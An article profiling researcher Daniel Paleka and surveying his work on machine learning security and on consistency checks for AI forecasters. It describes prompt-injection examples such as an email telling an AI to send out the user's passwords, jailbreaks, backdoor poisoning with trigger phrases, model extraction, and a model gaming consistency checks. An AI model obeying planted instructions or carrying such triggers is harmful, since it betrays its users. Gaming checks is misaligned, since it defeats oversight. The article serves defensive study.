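# Daniel Paleka: education, doctoral research at ETH Zurich and writing on AI safety

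## Education and the path to a doctorate in Zurich

Daniel Paleka is a researcher in machine learning security and AI safety who did doctoral work at ETH Zurich under Florian Tramèr. Machine learning security is the study of how attackers can make machine learning systems fail or leak information, and how to defend against them. AI safety is the broader effort to keep AI systems from doing harm, including unintended harm. Paleka has published research and written a newsletter about AI research since 2022.

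Most of the papers are about either attacks on models or ways to judge a model's answers when nobody knows the right one. The attacks include tampering with a model's training data and recovering hidden parts of a commercial model by sending it queries. The main test case for judging answers is forecasts of future events.

### Around 2022

The lab's staff list, Tramèr's CV and the publication databases do not list Paleka's earlier degrees or any internships or fellowships. They also do not give the start date of his doctorate. He cannot have begun it under Tramèr at ETH before 2022, when Tramèr became an assistant professor there, according to Tramèr's CV of January 2026.

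In a newsletter post from about November 2025, Paleka mentions having written 34 posts "during my PhD". That post was the latest of 35 issues as of June 2026, according to Reletter's directory entry *Daniel Paleka's Newsletter*, which puts the newsletter's start about four years earlier. If Paleka's count is exact, all 34 earlier posts date from the doctorate, which must then have been under way when the first one came out in 2022.

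In his first paper, *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise* (July 2022), Paleka and Amartya Sanyal, then at the ETH AI Center, proved that, given enough data, a classifier that fits wrong labels in its training data becomes easier to fool. A March 2023 version of the paper lists Paleka in ETH's computer science department. His first paper with Tramèr, from October 2022, examined the filter meant to stop the image generator Stable Diffusion from showing unsafe pictures. It won a best paper award at a workshop on machine learning safety that December.

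It is less clear how Paleka came to the field, but comments Paleka left, apparently around 2022, on an online forum for people who study and promote human progress show some interests. Paleka hoped the forum's ideas would spread beyond small elite circles, arguing that a general mood of decline makes a society less able to act, but objected to the forum's "progress maximalism".

In one of these exchanges, another user had argued that science is getting harder, meaning that discoveries as important as the old ones now take more effort. Paleka asked how this fit with machine learning from 2012 to 2022. Paleka wrote that the groundbreaking papers of that decade were not technically impressive, and that their potential effects went far beyond what anyone had plausibly predicted ten years earlier. Paleka allowed that most other sciences might be getting harder, which seems right, since a single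 fast-moving field can't refute a claim about science as a whole.

Elsewhere Paleka asked whether the other person could name a skill at which some people would still beat the best AI models in 2030, 2040 or 2050, and found it curious that so few people offered answers. In another comment, Paleka criticized an essay on nuclear weapons for giving no source for its key claim, that existing arsenals could kill everyone.

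Paleka also proposed a prize for people who provide free public goods on the internet, such as reference sites and open-source software. One objection was that AI would soon make such work obsolete. Paleka replied that in many possible futures AI would automate everything except the parts people are passionate about, making motivation the bottleneck. The comments are evidence of what interested Paleka at the time, but they don't explain the choice of career, and it would be a stretch to connect one question about 2040 to the later forecasting research.

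### What machine learning security studies

Machine learning researchers usually measure a model's average performance by counting its mistakes on fresh, randomly drawn examples, but an attacker does not choose inputs at random. Paleka's paper with Sanyal defines this difference precisely. For a classifier f and a function g that gives the true answer for every input, ordinary test error is the probability that f(x) ≠ g(x) for a random input x. Adversarial risk is the probability that some input z within a distance ρ of x has f(z) ≠ g(x).

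The distance ρ limits how much the attacker can change an input. For a picture, it might be the largest change that a person would fail to notice. When ρ is zero, the two probabilities are the same. As ρ grows, adversarial risk stays the same or rises, because the attacker has more inputs to choose from. So a classifier might get 99 pictures in 100 right and still get a slightly altered copy of nearly every picture wrong. Researchers call such a copy an adversarial example.

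Other attacks include data poisoning, in which attackers tamper with training data to change what a model learns, and model extraction, in which they recover a model's private parameters or design from its answers to queries. In prompt injection, a newer attack that came with language models, the attacker plants text in something the model will read so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of its user's.

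The method is much the same in all of these. A researcher specifies what the attacker can see and change and what counts as success, then attempts the attack. One success is enough to prove a weakness, but a failed attempt proves much less because the next attacker may be cleverer. This is a big reason people in the field publish so many attacks.

### Florian Tramèr and the SPY Lab

Tramèr studied computer science at EPFL in Lausanne and received his doctorate from Stanford in 2021 under the cryptographer Dan Boneh, with a thesis on measuring and enhancing the security of machine learning. He spent a year as visiting faculty at Google Brain in Zurich before ETH hired him. At ETH he leads the Secure and Private AI (SPY) Lab, which describes its usual approach as "designing attacks that probe the worst-case performance of a system" to understand the system and make it safer.

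Much of the lab's recent work is on AI agents, language models that can act for a user, for instance by reading and sending email. The lab's benchmark AgentDojo measures how well these agents resist attacks, and won first prize in May 2025 in SafeBench, a competition for safety benchmarks. The lab has also shown that "unlearning" techniques, which are meant to remove knowledge from a language model, often leave that knowledge in place.

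Andrei Baroian, a master's student, describes working in the group in an interview for Calculemus' *Frontier Talks* series. His example of a prompt injection is an email that tells any AI reading it to reply with the user's passwords. He tried to build a stronger version of this attack by hiding the instructions inside an image, but every attempt failed. The group realised that the failure was useful, because an agent that gets a screenshot of an email instead of the pasted text is far less likely to obey instructions in it. They planned a paper on that defence the same day.

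Baroian calls the atmosphere "relaxed, but serious" and says that the lab discusses the latest AI news every day at lunch, including the prospect of AI with general, human-like ability. This is one student's impression, and Baroian doesn't mention Paleka, but it suggests that a doctoral student there would have heard a lot about the long-term future of AI as well as the security of current models.

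### Where security meets AI safety

Tramèr himself made the connection to AI safety in a profile published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks. He argues that new abilities sometimes emerge suddenly, so AI systems can go from nearly useless to widely deployed in a very short time, and it is hard to predict what they will soon be able to do. He concludes that researchers should look for possible threats to human existence before those threats fully appear, and adds that such research can already be useful.

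Funders seem to agree that the work of Tramèr's group belongs to AI safety. His CV lists six grants from 2024, with funders including Open Philanthropy, FAR AI and the AI Safety Fund, and Schmidt Sciences' *Florian Tramèr* places him in the AI Safety Science programme. His interest in the field dates back to at least 2018, when he gave a guest lecture in a Stanford seminar on AI safety as a doctoral student.

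Still, security and safety start from different worries. A security researcher imagines an opponent who searches for an input that breaks a system. Many AI safety researchers worry about a system that goes wrong without an opponent, perhaps because training gave it a goal its designers did not want. Baroian makes the same distinction between people who misuse models and models that go rogue, and worries more about misuse.

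The best reason to connect security and AI safety is that an average score can hide what matters in both. Suppose an email agent handles ten thousand messages correctly, then gives away its user's passwords on the next one. Its average score would still be excellent despite the serious harm to the user. People trained in security have a lot of practice looking for such rare failures, which is also useful for finding out whether a well-behaved model would behave badly in an unusual situation.

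The connection has limits, though. An attack shows what a model does under deliberate pressure, within the limits the researcher set. It provides less evidence about what the model would do unprompted, and even less about a model that behaves well only because it can detect that it is being watched. Some security problems also affect AI safety only indirectly. Copying a company's secret parameters primarily harms the company, but it becomes a safety problem if whoever holds the copy can run the model without the company's safeguards.

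Paleka's work on poisoned data and model extraction assumes an attacker. He has also worked on consistency checks, which test whether a model's answers to related questions fit together. This work doesn't assume an attacker, because a model can contradict itself without being attacked.

### Collaborators and shared projects

dblp's *Daniel Paleka*, an entry in a bibliography of computer science, contained eleven separate works in July 2025, once preprints and their published versions count as one. Tramèr is a co-author of eight. The exceptions are the paper with Sanyal, a benchmark of advanced reasoning from 2023, and a 2024 paper with Andy Arditi, Neel Nanda and others on how language models refuse requests. The busiest year was 2024, when six of the eleven appeared in a journal or at a conference.

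Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who was at Anthropic by 2026, worked with Paleka on poisoning web-scale datasets and on extracting part of a commercial language model. Javier Rando, another of Tramèr's doctoral students, worked with him on the Stable Diffusion paper, a long survey of open problems in language model safety, and a competition in which teams attacked and defended models that held a secret. Edoardo Debenedetti, also from the SPY Lab, ran that competition with them. Lukas Fluri and Paleka were joint first authors of a 2023 paper on consistency checks for models that outperform humans.

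Several of these people worked together again on a privacy project. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), by Lermen, Paleka and colleagues including Tramèr and Carlini, showed that language models can identify the owners of pseudonymous accounts from what they have written.

In *You should delay engineering heavy research*, a post from around the start of 2025, Paleka reviewed the previous year's papers and described the work behind them. Paleka was second of thirteen authors on the extraction paper and contributed mostly "some 10 pages of math and algorithmic tinkering". For the survey, Paleka wrote about prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The competition was mainly engineering, and most of the effort went into the platform on which the teams played. Paleka also spent a lot of time on engineering for the December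 2024 forecasting paper. Paleka concluded that the year's work had made for "a stronger researcher", even where the timing of a project now looked wrong.

### The thesis and the present role

Whether Paleka has finished the doctorate is unclear. The post from about November 2025 looks back on the posts written "during my PhD", which suggests that Paleka had finished or was about to. But Tramèr's CV still listed Paleka in the current group in January 2026, with an arrow from Rando's name to Anthropic and no arrow beside Paleka's. The deanonymization paper, from February 2026, also gives Paleka's affiliation as ETH Zurich.

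The SPY Lab's home page still listed Paleka as a PhD student in April 2026. This is weak evidence that he was still a student, because the page's newest news item was almost a year old and it still listed Rando as a PhD student too. Paleka's entry in the publication database csauthors contained no doctoral thesis in May 2026, but this is also weak evidence, since a thesis can take a while to reach such a database, if it gets there at all.

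The last firm date for Paleka at ETH is therefore February 2026. None of these records includes a thesis defence date or a later employer. In June 2026, Reletter listed the newsletter's author as an "AI safety researcher", without an institution.

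## Papers on the security of machine learning models

### Wrong labels and adversarial examples

Most large datasets contain label noise, meaning that some examples have the wrong label, like a photo of a cat labelled "dog". A big enough neural network can fit such a dataset exactly, including the mistakes, so it answers "dog" for that photo. Researchers call this interpolation. It often does surprisingly little damage to a model's accuracy on new pictures. Paleka and Sanyal, who contributed equally to their paper, studied how it affects a model under attack.

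Suppose every input is a point on a line 100 units long, and the right answer is always "cat". The training set has 1,000 points scattered along the line, 10 of them wrongly labeled "dog". A classifier can fit all 1,000 labels by answering "dog" in a sliver 0.001 units wide around each mislabeled point and "cat" everywhere else. The slivers add up to 0.01 units, so the classifier is right on 99.99% of new inputs.

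If an attacker can move any input by up to 2 units, every input within 2 units of a sliver is vulnerable, which is about a third of the line after accounting for overlaps. With 10,000 training points and the same rate of wrong labels, ordinary accuracy is still 99.9%, but the attacker can cause an error on about 98% of inputs. The larger training set makes the model easier to attack because it contains more wrong labels.

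The theorem makes this general. It assumes that the training inputs are independent draws from some distribution μ, that each label is wrong with probability η, and that the classifier fits every label. Pick any closed and bounded region C of the input space, and let μ(C) be the share of inputs that fall inside it. Let N be the smallest number of balls of radius ρ/2 that cover C, where ρ is how far the attacker can move an input. If the number of training examples m satisfies

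m ≥ (8N / (μ(C)·η)) · log(2N/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the adversarial risk is at least μ(C)/4. If C contains all possible inputs, the attacker can cause an error on at least a quarter of them.

The proof relies on the fact that two points in a ball of radius ρ/2 are never more than ρ apart. One mislabelled training point therefore endangers all the inputs of its true class in the same ball. With enough data, every ball that holds a decent share of the inputs will probably contain a mislabelled point. An earlier theorem, by Sanyal and others in 2021, assumed that the inputs clump together in dense balls that each contain a single class. The new theorem drops both assumptions and holds for any type of classifier, however it was trained.

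This generality requires far more data. In the example above, with δ = 0.05, the formula needs about 300,000 training points to guarantee a risk of 25%, whereas 10,000 were enough for 98%. It is impractical for images because N grows exponentially with the number of pixels. For MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, Paleka and Sanyal calculated that the theorem would need more than 10^784 examples, although experiments had already shown the effect with 50,000.

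Paleka and Sanyal also proved that no equally general theorem could be much stronger, by constructing a case where a classifier fits exponentially many noisy examples and still resists attack. The theorem shows that interpolating noise must eventually make a classifier vulnerable, but it doesn't explain why real networks become vulnerable so early. They suspected that neural networks tend to learn functions that make each wrong label more harmful than necessary. For networks with one hidden layer, they conjectured that far fewer examples would be enough to cause this vulnerability.

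The harm also depends on which labels are wrong. Paleka and Sanyal proved that random errors are nearly as harmful as errors chosen by an attacker, given a somewhat larger dataset and twice the radius ρ. Human errors did less damage. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, human annotators had mislabelled about 9% of the images. A network that fitted those labels exactly was almost as robust as one trained on clean labels, while the same rate of random errors clearly reduced robustness. This is probably because people mislabel unusual images, which have few similar images near them for an attacker to exploit. The result is reassuring about carelessly labelled datasets but does not extend to datasets that someone has tampered with.

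### Poisoning datasets collected from the web

By 2023 there were hundreds of papers on data poisoning, most of them based on the assumption that an attacker could already change the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues investigated whether an attacker could actually do this in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). Paleka was fourth of the nine authors.

Many image datasets are too large or too legally awkward to distribute as files, so their makers publish a list of web links with captions. People who want to train a model download the pictures from those links, perhaps years later. By then the pictures may have changed, because website owners replace files and some let their domain names lapse. A stranger can buy a lapsed name and decide what the old links return. Unless the dataset includes a way to check the pictures, the person downloading them can't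 tell whether they differ from the ones the dataset's makers saw.

The researchers looked at ten such datasets. The share of images on lapsed domains ranged from 0.71% for LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million images released in 2021, to 6.48% for a much smaller set from 2010. Not all of those domains were for sale, but at 2023 prices $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The researchers bought a few of the lapsed domains and, over six months, counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They answered requests with an error message instead of an image, and found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack.

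To test whether changing a hundredth of a percent of a dataset could do harm, the team replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the set, and trained a model on it. The model misclassified the chosen target image in 60% of attempts. In a second test, the team tried to make the Stable Diffusion safety filter, which Paleka had studied the year before, flag a chosen harmless image as unsafe, and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

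Text datasets have a related weakness. Many include Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots of all its articles on a regular schedule. If someone vandalizes a page just before a snapshot, the bad text stays in the snapshot even if volunteers repair the page minutes later. The researchers estimated that an attacker could get bad edits into 6.5% of English articles this way, though they thought bans and limits on editing would keep the real figure well below that.

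For the link lists, the team proposed that dataset makers publish a cryptographic hash of every image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. The downloading software then discards any image that doesn't match its hash. Six of the ten datasets adopted this, and the team added the check to the most popular download tool. But three datasets released after the paper's first version still had no hashes.

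Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. A strict check would discard all the others, though many had probably changed for innocent reasons such as resizing. Losing these images may be part of the reason people don't always check.

For Wikipedia, the team proposed taking the snapshot of articles in random order, or holding it back while trusted editors undo vandalism. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from about 50% to 90%. The team told Wikipedia about the weakness, and researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation acknowledged it.

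Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents whatever the model's size. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. At every size 250 documents were enough, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Most earlier work had expressed the amount of poison needed as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that larger models, with their larger training sets, would be harder to attack.

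This makes the 2023 paper more worrying than it seemed at the time, because a seemingly negligible share of the training data can hold far more than 250 documents. But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and in a related experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The number of poisoned documents also seems to matter mainly for hidden triggers of this kind. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan measured a model's general quality instead in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), and found that the damage grew with the share of bad text, roughly as a power law.

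Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) followed up more directly in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in one modern training set, so they looked at public comments across the whole web. Using a simulation that posted nothing on real sites, they estimated that planted comments could reach the training data through about 0.13% of crawled pages. The poisoned data shifted the models' preferences between rival companies, but the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant removed much of the effect. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of it, and one with 709 million kept under 15%. This suggests that larger models lose more of the effect, which is somewhat reassuring after the 2025 result, though the largest model tested had only 1.3 billion parameters.

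### Stealing part of a commercial model

A language model chooses its next token, a word or piece of a word, by scoring every token in its vocabulary. There may be 100,000 of them, but the model computes all the scores from a much shorter internal vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The length of that list is the model's width. Companies often keep the width secret, partly because it hints at the model's total size. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that the width can be worked out from the scores.

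Take a toy model with five words and an internal vector (a, b) of length two. Suppose its last layer computes the scores like this:

- cat: a
- dog: b
- sat: a + b
- ran: 2a − b
- the: 3b − a

If the internal vector is (1, 2), the scores are (1, 2, 3, 0, 5). If it is (3, 1), they are (3, 1, 4, 5, 0). If it is (4, 3), they are (4, 3, 7, 5, 5), which is the sum of the first two lists. Every list of scores this model can produce is a multiple of the first list plus a multiple of the second. The lists therefore all lie on a plane, although five scores could in principle vary in five independent ways. Someone who saw only the scores could find at most two independent lists and conclude that the internal vector has length two.

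In general, let h be the width, l the size of the vocabulary, and W the last layer, a matrix with l rows and h columns. Let Q be a matrix whose columns are n lists of scores. Then Q = W·H, where the columns of H are the internal vectors, so the rank of Q (the number of independent columns) can't be more than h. With enough varied lists, the rank is almost always exactly h.

Computers round numbers, so the extra lists are never perfectly dependent. The researchers therefore looked for a sudden drop in the singular values of Q, which measure how much the scores vary in each independent direction. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model of width 2,048, the drop came after 2,047 values. In tests on six open models from the GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA families, the estimate was within one of the true width for five. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but was estimated at 757 because it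 uses only 757 directions at normal precision.

The same calculation also recovers the last layer, up to an unknown h × h matrix. In the toy case, an observer can find the plane but not the axes the model uses inside it. For instance, doubling every internal vector and halving every number in W would leave all the scores unchanged, so an observer can't tell from the scores which version is real. The paper proves that this ambiguity is unavoidable for the usual model designs.

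With OpenAI's permission, the team then tried the attack on five of its commercial models.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

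OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the team not to publish the two GPT-3.5 widths. Google's PaLM-2 was also vulnerable.

The attack recovers only the last layer. Everything before it involves non-linear steps, which break the simple argument about planes, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to go further. They also saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. The result mattered because nobody had extracted exact parameters from a deployed model of this kind before, and many experts, including some of the paper's authors, had considered such attacks impractical.

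The team's blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), gives the timeline. Some of them had the idea in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realized it would work on commercial models. They had a working attack in November and warned the affected companies in December. Google changed its service after the standard 90 days, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both limited the features the attack relied on, which made it much more expensive but still possible. Companies such as Anthropic had never offered one of those features, so the attack didn't work on their models. The paper came out later that March and won a best paper award at ICML, a major machine learning conference, according to TWIML AI's *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model with Nicholas Carlini*.

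Paleka, who worked mostly on the mathematics and algorithms, has since noted that another group independently did much of the same work and published it a week later. The description fits *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024), which made the same observation about scores and described the two papers as concurrent. It estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, making public a figure for the model family whose widths OpenAI wanted to keep private.

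Finlayson and colleagues took a different view, suggesting that companies might want to keep the property they had found as a feature. The plane on which a model's scores lie works as a signature, and customers could use it to check whether a company has quietly swapped or altered the model they are paying for. That's a fair point, though a company could presumably offer such a check without also revealing the model's design.

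A model's scores can leak information about its input as well as its design. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that even the top 20 scores were enough to guess, better than chance, details of the input that the user had not asked about.

### Other security work in 2024

Paleka also contributed to three broader projects that year. One was a report on a capture-the-flag competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, in which contestants tried to protect or extract a model's secret. dblp lists him third of 21 authors. The organizers published the data for other researchers, although the models used are now out of date.

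Paleka contributed the material on jailbreaks and prompt injection to the survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, and is its fourth author. He has said that writing it did a lot to clarify his thinking about how robust language models are.

In the third paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Andy Arditi and colleagues, including Paleka, examined what happens inside a model when it refuses a harmful request. They found that refusal in the open models they studied depended largely on one direction in the model's internal activity, which suggested that safety training had provided rather weak protection. Paleka credits the paper with helping later research, including work at Meta on making models more resistant to jailbreaks.

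## Consistency checks and AI forecasting

Since 2023, Paleka has published on how to judge a model's answers when nobody knows the right ones, either because the model is better at the task than any person or because the answer lies in the future. This is harder than judging whether an attack on a model has worked, which is usually clear because, for example, the poisoned model mislabels the chosen picture or OpenAI confirms the model width that the attack recovered.

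### Finding errors without knowing the answer

Suppose that before the 2026 World Cup a model gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning, but only a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. A team can't win without getting through the group stage, so at least one of the forecasts is wrong. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned this kind of reasoning into a general method.

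A consistency check needs two relations that people can verify. The first, P, holds between inputs, and the second, Q, holds between outputs. The tester chooses them so that whenever P is true of some inputs, Q must be true of the correct answers, whatever those are. A model f is consistent if, for all inputs,

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

In the football example, P is "the first event can't happen without the second" and Q is "the second probability is at least as high as the first".

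If a model's forecasts fail a consistency check, at least one of them is wrong, but the check doesn't show which. Consistency checks are much better at showing that a model is unreliable than that it is reliable, because a model can pass them with uninformative forecasts. For example, a model that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question always satisfies the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%.

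Fluri and colleagues first tried the method on chess engines, which play far better than any human. People can see whether an engine wins, but they often can't tell whether it has evaluated a position correctly. The engine Leela Chess Zero scores each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a position has no pawns and no castling, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't affect the game, so the score shouldn't change. In 200,000 random positions of this kind, the score changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2%, by more than 0.25 in 0.6%, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

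Some of these errors would matter in a real game. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After Black made the move, Leela's estimate fell to 0%, because the move gave White a chance to checkmate. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures only by a factor of three to seven. The team also wrote a program to search for bad cases, and it found very large errors up to nine times as often as random sampling did.

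For forecasting, the team asked two OpenAI models 380 questions in 1,220 versions. The table shows how often each model's answers broke a rule badly (by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1).

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts move only in the possible direction (the 100-metre world record can't get slower) | 42.0% | 16.0% |
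| Bayes' rule: P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better on every rule except the last, Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues took this as a sign that complicated checks might keep finding errors as models improve. The Bayes' rule scores aren't directly comparable with the others, because the team scored the square root of the gap. A gap of just 0.04 therefore counted as bad, while the first rule allowed a gap of 0.2. The small improvement on Bayes' rule is still informative, since the team scored both models on the same scale.

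The team also tried to make the models more consistent by telling them to write down the opposite of each question and answer both together. This cut GPT-4's failure rate on opposite questions from 10.9% to 2.9%, but it did not make the model more consistent in general, as its failure rate on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

The third subject was law, where even experts disagree about the right decision. The team asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then changed their criminal records. In 78 cases the model refused bail at first but granted it when the suspect's record was worse. Another model predicted whether a court would find a human rights violation. When it predicted no violation, rewording the fact it relied on most reversed the prediction half the time.

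### Scoring contradictions by a trader's profit

The 2023 paper used a different scale for each rule, so there was no good way to add up the results. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) solved this by treating a model's probabilities as prices and calculating how much a trader could make from them.

Suppose a model gives 60% to an event and 60% to its opposite. A trader sells one bet on each at $0.60 and collects $1.20. Exactly one of the bets will win, so the trader pays out $1.00 and keeps $0.20 whatever happens.

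If the prices never moved, the trader could repeat this forever, and even a tiny contradiction would yield unlimited profit. The actual score therefore assumes a market where prices move as people trade and the reward for moving a price depends on its logarithm. The trader does best here by pushing both prices down to 50%. If the event happens, the trader loses log(0.6/0.5), about 0.18, on the first bet and gains log(0.5/0.4), about 0.22, on the second. If it doesn't happen, the first bet gains 0.22 and the second loses 0.18. The trader is therefore guaranteed a profit of about 0.04.

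In general, if the model gives probability a to an event and b to its opposite, the profit is

−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

This score is zero when a and b add up to 1, and it penalizes contradictions more when a probability is near 0 or 1. Probabilities of 50% and 60% miss the correct total by ten points, as do 89% and 1%, but the first pair scores 0.01 and the second about 0.06. The larger penalty seems right, because the second pair puts the chance that the event won't happen at both 11% and 1%. The team counted any score of 0.01 or more as a failure.

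They applied ten rules to eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. One set of 242 questions, counted after filtering, came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. A language model wrote the other set from news articles, and the team used 1,000 of those questions. All the events had been decided by late August 2024, after the models' training data ended, so the team could check whether the more consistent models were also more accurate.

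They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. In the table below, a correlation near 1 means models with fewer contradictions had better Brier scores. The failure rates are for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on the questions from forecasting sites.

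| Rule | o1-mini failures | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Reworded questions get the same answer | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 |
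| All ten rules together | – | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Consistency on the rule linking P(A), P(B given A) and P(A and B) was the best predictor of accuracy. This rule did well on both sets of questions, as did a longer version with three events, so the result is less likely to be a lucky pick from the ten rules tested. However, better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, and scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with forecasting accuracy. All ten rules together were only slightly more informative than the exam. Paleka and colleagues also acknowledged that they had tested a limited range of forecasters.

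They then tried to use the checks to improve a model. Their program asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions and replaced its contradictory answers with the prices the trader would have set. The new answers were more consistent on the rules the program enforced, but not reliably more consistent on other rules or more accurate. This is a serious problem for training models to be consistent, because a model could learn to pass the checks without learning anything about the world.

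Paleka has called the paper "a scalable oversight paper in disguise". Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot readily check themselves. For example, supervisors may be unable to tell whether a future model's economic policy or design for a safer AI is good. Forecasting is a convenient test case because nobody can check a forecast when it is made, but the outcome later shows whether the method of supervision worked. The results were fairly encouraging for judging models but discouraging for improving them. The team also released 3,000 checks on questions about events up to 2028, most of which still have no known answer.

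### How the future leaks into tests

Backtesting is a more common way to test forecasting models without waiting for outcomes. Researchers ask a model about events that have already happened but that it shouldn't know about. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Paleka, Goel and colleagues argued that many such tests are less trustworthy than they look.

Sometimes a question's inclusion in a test reveals its answer. In 2021 someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A researcher could include this question in a 2025 test because her death in 2022 had settled it. But a forecaster who knows the test takes place in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026 and a yes could not have been confirmed yet. The team found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier dataset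 and 10% in another.

Writing questions from old news articles creates a different problem, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would ask beforehand. The team estimated that over 90% of that dataset was similarly overspecific, though they admitted this was subjective. They also criticized Paleka's own 2024 news questions, which is a reason to put more weight on the results from forecasting sites in the table above.

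Search engines are another source of leaks. Many AI forecasters search the web, so researchers limit the results to pages from before a certain date. But owners update old pages without changing the date, and the search engine ranks results using current information. When the team searched for "wuhan" with a limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the pandemic. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020, at least a year before the attack on the Capitol, returned articles about American politics.

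Even without a search engine, a model may have information about events after its official cutoff date. GPT-4o, with an official cutoff of October 2023, answered that it knew of no meeting between Biden and Xi that year. When the team told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. This example isn't conclusive, since the press was already discussing a November visit in October and the model could have guessed the day. It is safest to use only events from after the model's release.

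### Why a good score may not carry over

Even without leaks, a test can give good scores to models that can't forecast. Many questions come from prediction markets, where people have already published their probabilities, and a model that finds and copies these will match human performance. Paleka and colleagues suggested giving models the market price and measuring how much they improve on it.

Forecasters can also improve their chances of finishing first by gambling. If a test has 100 questions that all depend on an election with even odds, an honest forecaster answers 50% every time and scores 0.25. A gambler who picks a winner and answers every question with 0% or 100% has an even chance of scoring a perfect 0 or a 1. The gambler does worse on average but beats the honest forecaster half the time, and if many gamblers enter, one of them will probably finish first. The winner of a 2022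 forecasting contest admitted to choosing answers in order to win, even though this made their forecasts somewhat less accurate. The team recommended testing over several separate periods so that one lucky guess can't decide the result.

The questions may also be a poor sample of what people want to know. About half of the 6,402 questions in one version of ForecastBench, a public benchmark, came from a single database of armed conflicts and followed a few templates.

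The team had no proof that any of these flaws had inflated a published result. They claimed that the results were hard to trust because models could have used the shortcuts, so it was up to the people claiming that AI matched human forecasters to rule this out.

### Training forecasters and choosing questions

The same leaks make it hard to train a forecaster with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for good outcomes instead of showing it correct answers. A model that learns who won an election and is then trained on a question about the earlier primaries has a large hint. Putting the questions in date order removes the hint, but then the model only learns to predict a short way ahead. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attempt that used 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and showed the model only headlines from before a randomly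 chosen date. This guards against the obvious leaks, as long as the search service's dates are correct.

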